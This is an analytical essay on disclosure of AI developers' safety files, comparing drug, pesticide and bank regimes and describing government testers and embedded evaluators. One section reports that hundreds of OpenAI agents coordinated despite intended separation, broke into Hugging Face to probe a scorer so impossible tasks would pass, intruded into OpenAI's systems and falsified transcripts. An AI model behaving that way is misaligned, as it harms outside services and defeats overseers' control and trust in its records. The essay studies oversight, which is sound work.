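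The ruling interprets the EU's public access law, so it could help someone who asks the Commission for an AI developer's file. If the Commission decided to release an evaluation report, the developer could not stop it merely by marking the whole report confidential. But the ruling does not require the Commission to release the report. EU courts have accepted general presumptions of confidentiality for files from competition and state aid investigations, and a file that the AI Office has collected while considering a fine looks more like one of those than like a drug application. The AI Act's confidentiality rules would strengthen the Commission's case for refusing.

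When the Court ruled, EU law also prevented a rival from relying on a company's trial data in its own application for eight years after approval, so PTC's competitor could read the report but could not use it to reach the market sooner. An AI developer has no comparable protection for a training method, which a rival could start using on the day it read the file. A developer's test results, which have little commercial value, are a closer match to trial results.

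### Glyphosate and information on emissions

Pesticide companies pay for most of the safety studies on their own products. They submit the studies to regulators, and until recently the public usually saw only the regulators' summaries. This secrecy became a political problem with glyphosate, the world's most widely used weedkiller. In March 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer, part of WHO, classified glyphosate as probably carcinogenic to humans, using only publicly available evidence. In November the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which also had the companies' unpublished studies, concluded that it was unlikely to cause cancer. The two bodies asked slightly different questions, but outsiders could not check how much of their disagreement was due to the unpublished studies.

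Anthony Tweedie, a researcher, took EFSA to court to obtain the two toxicity studies behind the daily dose that regulators considered acceptable. Heidi Hautala and three other members of the European Parliament also took it to court, to obtain the methods and results sections of the cancer studies. EFSA replied that publication would harm the companies' commercial interests.

On 7 March 2019 the General Court ruled for the applicants in both *Tweedie v EFSA* and *Hautala and Others v EFSA*. It relied on a rule in Regulation 1367/2006, which applies an international treaty on environmental information to EU bodies. Under that rule, if information relates to emissions into the environment, the public interest in disclosure is deemed to outweigh commercial interests. Farmers spray glyphosate on fields, so its release is intended, not hypothetical. The Court held that the public is entitled to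 know both what is released into the environment and how it might affect living things, so studies of toxicity and cancer counted as information on emissions.

This reasoning would not make most AI files public. A language model's architecture, training data and test scores are not emissions, however much harm the model might do. The information most likely to qualify is the training energy figure in the EU's documentation form, because power stations emit carbon dioxide to supply that energy. An applicant would still have to persuade a court that the figure was closely enough linked to real emissions. The special rule also excludes investigations into possible breaches of EU law.

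Legislators went further than the judges with Regulation 2019/1381, which has applied since 27 March 2021 and covers pesticides, food additives, genetically modified crops and other products that EFSA assesses. It requires EFSA to publish the supporting studies early enough in its assessment for outsiders to comment before it reaches a conclusion. Safety studies are public by default. Companies can ask EFSA to keep certain information secret, such as a manufacturing process, but must show that publishing it could significantly harm them. Publication does not give rivals permission to reuse the studies in their own applications.

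The regulation also requires companies and laboratories to notify EFSA when they commission a study for an application. This helps to address a problem that publishing a regulator's files cannot solve, which is that the regulator may never have received some studies. *Non-disclosure of developmental neurotoxicity studies obstructs the safety assessment of pesticides in the European Union* (Mie and Rudén, 2023) identified 35 studies of harm to the developing brain that companies had submitted to the US Environmental Protection Agency on pesticides the EU had also assessed. Companies had not given nine of them to the European authorities. The researchers were able to discover this because they could compare two regulators' records.

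Disclosing the glyphosate files had less dramatic results. EFSA had already given the members of parliament some raw data in 2016, and Christopher Portier, an American statistician, used it to argue that the agencies had missed eight significant increases in tumours. Portier had worked as a paid expert for lawyers suing over glyphosate. EFSA and the EU's chemicals agency considered his analysis but kept to their conclusions, and in November 2023 the EU renewed glyphosate's approval for ten years. Scientists who doubt that decision can now argue about tumours in particular groups of mice, which they could not do before they had seen the data.

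The pesticide court cases offer little help to someone seeking files on an AI model, but the pesticide legislation is a useful example. It separates evidence that a product is safe from information about how to make it. Legislators could separate an AI model's evaluations from its training methods in the same way, without treating the model as a form of pollution.

### Why bank supervisors keep secrets

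Banking provides the best argument for confidentiality. A bank lends money for years but promises to repay depositors whenever they ask. Suppose it owes depositors $100 million. Its loans will bring in $110 million if it waits, but only $80 million if it has to sell them this week. The bank is sound as long as most people leave their money in it. If everyone demands repayment at once, it can pay only $80 million, and the last people in the queue get nothing. So even a depositor who knows the loans are good has a reason to withdraw her money if she expects others to. Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig set out this logic in a 1983 model of bank runs.

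An official's warning could start such a run. American examiners grade each bank from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) on its capital, the quality of its loans, its management and other factors, and a bank may not publish its grade. Confidentiality gives the bank's managers time to correct problems. If a newspaper reported that a bank had received a 4, depositors might withdraw their money before the managers could act. Deposit insurance makes insured customers less likely to run, but it does not cover large deposits in full.

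During the financial crisis the US authorities decided that secrecy was doing more harm than disclosure would. Investors knew that some large banks were weak but not which ones, so they distrusted them all. In early 2009 the Federal Reserve and other supervisors tested how the 19 largest banks would fare in a deep recession. On 7 May they published each bank's results, including its estimated losses on each type of loan and the amount of new capital it needed. They estimated total losses of about $600 billion over two years and told ten banks to raise about $75 billion between them.

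Confidence improved, although the Treasury had also promised to supply capital that banks could not raise privately, so weak banks had a source of funds when their results came out. Peristiani, Morgan and Savino (2010), in *The Information Value of the Stress Test and Bank Opacity*, studied share prices around the announcement. They found that investors had already largely identified which banks were short of capital, but learned the size of each shortfall from the results.

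Published test results can also give false reassurance. In July 2010, European supervisors announced that only seven of 91 banks had failed their stress tests. Ireland's two largest banks passed, but four months later the cost of rescuing the country's banks helped force it to seek an international bailout.

Goldstein and Sapra (2014) conclude in *Should Banks' Stress Test Results Be Disclosed?* that disclosure is beneficial overall, but they identify four drawbacks. Banks insure one another against losses and may stop once everyone knows which of them is likely to need help. Managers may choose investments that look good in the test even if they are worse for the bank. Investors may overreact to an official result because each expects the others to react to it. If officials publish a great deal, investors may do less research of their own, which leaves officials with less to learn from market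 prices.

Two of these drawbacks have close parallels in AI. Developers can train models to do well on a known test, as the results from Chatbot Arena suggest. The Fed long kept the detailed models behind its stress tests secret for much the same reason, although in October 2025 it proposed publishing them for comment. Outside researchers might also stop examining a model once the AI Office announced that it had passed, particularly if funders thought the question was settled. The office could reduce that risk by stating publicly what it had not tested.

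The danger of a bank run has no good parallel in AI. If a hospital stops using a model because of a bad safety result, the model does not become less safe for anyone else. Investors might lose money, and a heavily indebted developer might fail, but other users would suffer far less than depositors who try to withdraw their money after a bank has run out. Supervisors still have reason to keep the details of a flaw secret until the developer has fixed it, but not to hide the existence of every bad result indefinitely.

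### What supervisors knew about Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank failed on 10 March 2023, a day after customers withdrew more than $40 billion. The Fed, the bank's main federal supervisor, published a review on 28 April led by Michael Barr, its vice chair for supervision. The Fed also released examination letters that it normally keeps confidential, so outsiders could see how confidential supervision had worked.

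Supervisors had noticed many of the bank's problems. When it failed, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as comparable banks. In late 2021 examiners had listed six weaknesses in how it prepared for a sudden demand for cash, the kind of demand that later caused it to fail, but they kept rating its liquidity as satisfactory. In the summer of 2022 they lowered their rating of its management and began preparing an agreement that would have committed the bank to improvements. The agreement was still unfinished when customers ran on the bank more than seven months later.

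Barr blamed the bank's managers first. He also found that supervisors had not fully understood the bank's weaknesses as it grew, and had not pressed it hard enough to correct those they did identify. The Fed had relaxed its rules for banks of that size after a 2018 law, and a change in supervisory policy had encouraged examiners to collect more evidence before acting. These failures could have happened without secrecy, but because the supervisors' findings were secret, no depositor, journalist or member of Congress could ask why they remained unresolved.

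Publishing the 31 findings in 2022 might have made the managers act, or might have caused the run a few months sooner. Public disclosure of the bank's losses did not prevent the run either. Its accounts for the end of 2022 showed that its long-term bonds were worth about $15 billion less than their value on its books, a gap nearly as large as its entire equity. Some investors and journalists noticed, but most depositors did not react until March, when the bank announced that it had sold other bonds at a loss and needed new capital.

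The case applies to AI better than the theory of bank runs does, because it concerns what happens after an official finds a problem, and the AI Office could be just as slow to act. The public could at least examine the bank supervisors' conduct afterwards, because the Fed chose to release the letters. The AI Act does not require the Commission to publish a similar review after a serious AI incident.

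### Fixed drugs and changing models

Medicines provide the strongest evidence for opening files, but they are unusually easy to study because drug regulators in the main markets have used a common format for study reports since the 1990s. German researchers checked how completely different documents reported 12 items that a reader needs to judge a trial, such as the method of assigning patients to treatments. Full study reports gave complete information on 90% of the items, compared with 46% for journal articles, according to *Access to regulatory data from the European Medicines Agency*. AI evaluations have no agreed list of this kind, so two developers can both report a "refusal rate" after using different questions, graders and extra instructions to the model.

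Turner and colleagues could combine 74 trials because most antidepressant trials measure depression on one of a few established scales. Anyone who received the complete safety files of five AI developers today would struggle to calculate one average from them. They could still check each developer's claims against its records and might find discarded tests, but they could not easily tell which model was safest.

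AI models also change faster than drugs. Patients in 2014 took chemically the same oseltamivir that Roche tested in the 1990s, so the Cochrane reviewers' four-year delay did not make their findings obsolete. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 only 75 days after GPT-6 Astra. If the AI Office had published a file on GPT-6 Astra within 120 days, following the EMA's timetable, the file could have appeared after GPT-6.2 was on sale. Developers also change a model's instructions and filters without renaming it, so a report would have to identify the exact version to be useful.

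These differences do not all favour secrecy. A researcher who doubts a public AI test result can often rerun the test in an afternoon, whereas a doctor who doubts a drug trial cannot repeat it, because that would take hundreds of patients and perhaps several years. The researcher needs the records she cannot recreate more, including those of tests on versions the developer never released. Developers also often retire old models within a year or two, after which the records may be the only evidence left.

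## Outside experts with confidential access

A developer can show its unpublished test records to outside experts who promise to protect its secrets and then tell the public what they concluded. How far the public should rely on those conclusions depends on who chose the experts, what they saw, who paid them and whether they could publish without the developer's consent.

### Government testing institutes

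The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test frontier models for their governments. Both are taxpayer-funded and choose their own staff, so a developer cannot pick a lenient examiner. But the institutes see only what developers agree to show them. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's agreements with both institutes as voluntary.

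The two institutes published their first joint test in November 2024, when CAISI was still called the US AI Safety Institute. They had tested an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. According to FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*, the model completed 90% of the cybersecurity tasks for non-experts and 36% of the tasks for apprentices. The testers also got it to give answers that its safeguards should have blocked. The institutes published these results about four weeks after the model's release.

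Anthropic and OpenAI have since given the institutes access to versions of their classifiers (filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs) that ordinary customers cannot use. Charnock and colleagues recount that government testers found weaknesses in these classifiers and that the companies used the findings to strengthen their safeguards.

This access can go far beyond the public's. The UK institute had already tested Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026, when, according to The Decoder, Anthropic was still offering the model only to selected technology and cybersecurity companies. A university could not have repeated the tests then, however well the institute described them, because it could not get the model. The institute probably also began testing GPT-6 Astra before the public could use it.

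A developer that dislikes an institute's report can refuse the next test. That may make the institute cautious about what it publishes, although it could also publicize the developer's refusal.

### The EU's scientific panel

The AI Act gives a legal role to one group of outside experts, the Commission's scientific panel. The Commission chooses up to 60 members, who must be independent of AI developers and publicly declare their interests. Under Article 90, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk category. The AI Office may then demand information or evaluate the model. The panel can also ask the Commission to request documents that the panel needs for its work, and the developer must answer the Commission.

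The panel must give reasons for an alert, and until it has seen a confidential file, those reasons have to come from published research, complaints or the members' own tests. The panel therefore works better when developers and scientists publish more. Its members must keep what they learn confidential, and Article 90 does not require anyone to publish an alert. If the AI Office ignored one, outsiders might not know, just as depositors did not know about the unresolved findings at Silicon Valley Bank.

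### Contracted evaluators

Most outside testing takes place under contracts that the developer writes. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from the company's own contracts. OpenAI chooses the evaluators, who sign non-disclosure agreements. It offers to pay all of them, in money or free use of its models, though some decline. Payment does not depend on the results. Evaluators get access to early versions of a model and, when the test requires it, to the raw chain of thought or to versions with fewer safeguards.

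Outside evaluators must submit their work to OpenAI for written approval before they publish it. OpenAI says that it checks for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and several evaluators have published critical work after such a review. However, the contract's definition of confidential information covers any model that OpenAI has not released by the proposed publication date, including the model's outputs and anything the evaluator learned by using it. If an evaluator found a flaw so serious that OpenAI abandoned the model, the evaluator could not tell other developers about the flaw unless OpenAI agreed.

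Contracted experts can also review a method without repeating the experiment. Before OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models, it trained versions of them to be as dangerous as it could, to estimate what a criminal might achieve. OpenAI showed outside experts its methods and results rather than having them repeat the training, which few could afford. It changed some of the training in response, and published which recommendations it had accepted and why it had rejected others. Readers could therefore see where the experts and the company disagreed, which they seldom can when a system card only summarises an outside test.

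Letting developers choose their examiners remains a weakness even when the examiners are honest, because a company can hire a group that asks about biology and leave out one that asks about the company's monitoring. Illinois will require outside audits from 2028.

### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI let outside researchers use its private records to study a serious failure. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR published its report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), on 26 August. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000.

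The team had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, including the raw chain of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent one another. It also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. It found that roughly 1,200 agents had been communicating, although OpenAI meant to keep them apart, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

METR's conclusion about why the agents broke into Hugging Face differed from OpenAI's first account. OpenAI had reported in July that they did it to steal the solutions to a cybersecurity test, according to The Decoder. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked. Many of them had tasks that turned out to be impossible, and they were looking for a way to make the scorer pass them anyway. The difference affects what OpenAI should do next, because protecting the answers better would not stop an agent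 that is after the scorer, whereas removing impossible tasks might take away much of its reason to cheat.

METR did not see OpenAI's August report before publication and did not check its claims. The report drew partly on METR's work, so agreement between the two is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate investigations would be.

OpenAI also set the scope of the investigation, which excluded earlier incidents during training, the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, and the company's plans for preventing another attack. The investigators depended on OpenAI for records. They began with about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion, and received a broader set of 1,196 after pointing out the gaps. METR estimated that the final collection covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on their main message board. The records were not fully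 reliable, because the agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts.

No one could have read all of this material in six days, so METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. The same model accounted for about 5% of the agents under investigation. METR caught the model making several errors and could not rule out that it had misled them. Another team might find some of the remaining mistakes if it had the same transcripts, but OpenAI has not released them.

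OpenAI could redact any information that was not already public. It allowed METR to publish only 30 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version, and removed some details of how the main model was trained and used. METR had secured the right to describe the scope and terms of its work. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions except where noted, but readers have to trust METR about that.

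METR also admits that its staff knew a report could discourage developers from inviting investigators in future, and that this influenced some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, though they stand by their findings. No redaction rule would remove this pressure. An air accident investigator with a legal right to examine the wreckage has much less reason to worry about being invited back.

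### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

Apollo Research thinks outsiders have to be present much earlier. It points out in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose well before any release. It wants evaluators to work inside the company with the same access as employees. Amodei had pledged something similar for Anthropic on 12 September, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it.

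Anthropic moved first, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started work. Six METR employees have desks, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted material (NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*). These terms are much better than those METR had at OpenAI in August. Days before the announcement, Reuters reported that both companies were seeking significant control over what outsiders could publish, so the evaluators seem to have gained something by negotiating.

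Evaluators cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic fears the architecture could leak because evaluators may also work for its competitors. The METR team is also separated from METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects. Anthropic says it will generally try to share architectural details when an assessment needs them, but even evaluators with almost an employee's access may still be unable to examine the model's basic design. The AI Office can demand this information, though the standard form asks for only about 20 words.

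Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators' practice of placing examiners inside large banks, but concedes that the comparison is imperfect. One difference is that a bank cannot choose or dismiss its examiners.

METR's standard policy is to refuse payment from developers for independent assessments. It can afford to, having announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. Anthropic directly pays another of its evaluators, Accenture, and the two companies already ran a joint business group, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody should assess a laboratory with which they have other significant business. Accenture may still do careful work, but it has more to lose than METR if Anthropic dislikes the result.

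### Embedded evaluators at OpenAI

OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a non-profit that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire is a company that analyses their internal workings. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire's findings are meant mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some of them.

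Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. The table compares Transluce's access terms with those of Apollo and two evaluators at Anthropic.

| Evaluator | What it can see | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Most internal systems; no customer data, privileged material or, normally, architecture | Its findings, without approval; narrow redactions that it can dispute publicly |
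| SecureBio, at Anthropic | Material for reviewing one chapter of a risk report, on chemical and biological weapons | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records, for four months | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | A handful of models and selected internal evaluations, for six weeks | A report on released models only, after redactions |

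Apollo also agreed to report what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that her team ran a safety test ten times and kept the best score, Apollo would have to find the ten results or get OpenAI to confirm them before reporting this. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could tell readers about the refusal and how it limited the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip, but it also gives the company some control over whether Apollo can report the kind of information that an official reading a file would miss.

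Transluce's restriction to publishing about released models is more serious. METR found that about 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. If Transluce found the same behaviour in such a model, the agreement would stop it from publishing the result. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings, so somebody outside the research teams would know. Transluce will also publish a list of the access it requested and whether OpenAI granted it. Its six weeks start in early December 2026, so it cannot finish before January.

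Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that safety researchers were disappointed. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. Tomek Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for the investigators of the Hugging Face attack before the company fired him. He said Altman's original promise of "employee-like access" was an overpromise that OpenAI now wanted to abandon quietly. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

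In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) says he thinks the four groups are credible, their investigations are useful, and OpenAI deserves credit for taking a voluntary step. But he does not think OpenAI has kept Altman's promise. Judging by the published terms, he seems right. Anthropic comes much closer to keeping its pledge in its agreement with METR, although its other evaluators have far less freedom.

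### A standards body run by the developers

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch their own standards organisation by early 2027, according to a report by The Information cited in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). The organisation would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The companies first wanted federal oversight of it, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration.

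The AI plan is modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that regulates American brokerage firms. FINRA's members fund it, but firms that deal with the public have to join, and FINRA can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, supervises FINRA. The AI plan has no such supervisor, and the new body's enforcement powers were still undecided in September. It is also unclear what the body would see or publish.

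Certifying auditors could still be valuable. Developers would find it harder to shop for a lenient auditor if the body required every auditor to have no other business with its clients and to publish the limits of its access. But if the three companies set weak standards, a certificate could make a friendly audit look more rigorous than it was.

### A legal right of access for researchers

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act already lets researchers obtain internal data from online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers can use the data to study systemic risks, such as the spread of illegal content or effects on elections. The companies neither choose the researchers nor approve their papers.

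A researcher applies to the regulator in the country where the platform is established, which for many American companies is Ireland. She must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose her funding and show that she can protect the data. If the regulator approves her, it sends the platform a reasoned request. The platform then has 15 days to object that it does not have the data, or that access would seriously endanger its security or its confidential information, including trade secrets. If it objects, it must propose another way to provide what she needs, and the regulator decides. She must publish her results free of charge.

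Researchers could not use this part of the law until 29 October 2025, when the detailed rules took effect. The first enforcement results concern a simpler duty in the same article, to give researchers data already publicly visible on the platform. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made such access too burdensome. That December it fined X €120 million for three breaches, including obstructing researchers' access to public data. If large companies resist sharing even public posts, AI developers would probably resist sharing training data much more strongly, and an AI version of Article 40 would need a regulator willing to fine them.

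Letting outside researchers apply for confidential access would still fill a gap in the AI Act. A scientist who thinks a model was trained on a benchmark's questions could apply to search the training data in a secure room at the developer's premises. She could then publish the number of matches without removing any data. At present, she has to hope that a developer invites her or that an official asks the same question.

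### Redacted reports and delayed release

Experts who can publish only some of their evidence can still let readers check part of their reasoning. When METR reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it had access to five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR tries to indicate where its conclusions depend on evidence that is not public. Readers can then test the rest of the argument and know which steps they have to take on trust.

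The more a company redacts from an outside study, the less readers can check. In November METR published a study of Anthropic's internal data, which found that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the company's many redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them on the grounds that the missing details might help rivals speed up too. That is a good reason to withhold a method, but it leaves readers who doubt the finding with little to judge except METR's competence and honesty.

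Delayed publication works differently because everyone eventually gets the evidence. A provision in OpenAI's standard terms releases evaluators from confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets. Outsiders can use a report published then to check whether an evaluator or official judged a model correctly, even if the model is no longer in use. Until the report is published, they have to trust the people who have read it. They also have to trust that nobody changed the report before publication to make it look better, which the developer could do if it kept the only copy.

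### Proving that a file has not changed

A developer can remove that last doubt on the day it writes the file, without showing the contents to anyone. A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short code, which is 256 bits long for the common function SHA-256. The same file always gives the same code, but changing a single comma gives a completely different code. Nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same code. The best general method needs about 2^128 attempts, which would take roughly ten trillion years at a billion billion attempts per second.

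The developer picks a long random number, r, joins it to the file and publishes

h = SHA-256(r, file)

Later the developer gives the file and r to the public, or only to a court or the AI Office. Anyone who has both can repeat the calculation. If the result is h, the file existed when the developer published h and has not changed since.

The random number r prevents guessing. A parameter count between 100 billion and 10 trillion, given to two significant figures, has only about 180 possible values, so without r a rival could hash all of them in an instant and see which one matched.

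If OpenAI had published a hash of its GPT-4 loss prediction when training began, readers would not have had to trust the company about when it made the prediction. The AI Office could likewise ask developers to publish a hash of each version of their technical documentation, which they now keep themselves for ten years. The Office would not have to store the files, so there would be no extra copy for hackers to steal.

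A hash doesn't show that the contents are true, since a false training figure can be hashed as easily as a correct one. A developer could also publish hashes of five predictions and reveal only the one that came true. To prevent this, the developer would have to state in advance what each hash covers, and readers would have to notice if it never released some of the files. Only a law or a contract can force it to release a file that turns out to be embarrassing.

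Hashes also work with redaction. The developer can hash each passage of a report separately, with its own random number, and then hash the list of codes to get a single code for the whole document:

H = SHA-256(h₁, h₂, …, hₙ)

If it later decides that the third passage is no longer sensitive, it publishes that passage, its random number and the codes for the others. Readers can recompute H and confirm that the passage was in the original report, while the rest stays secret.
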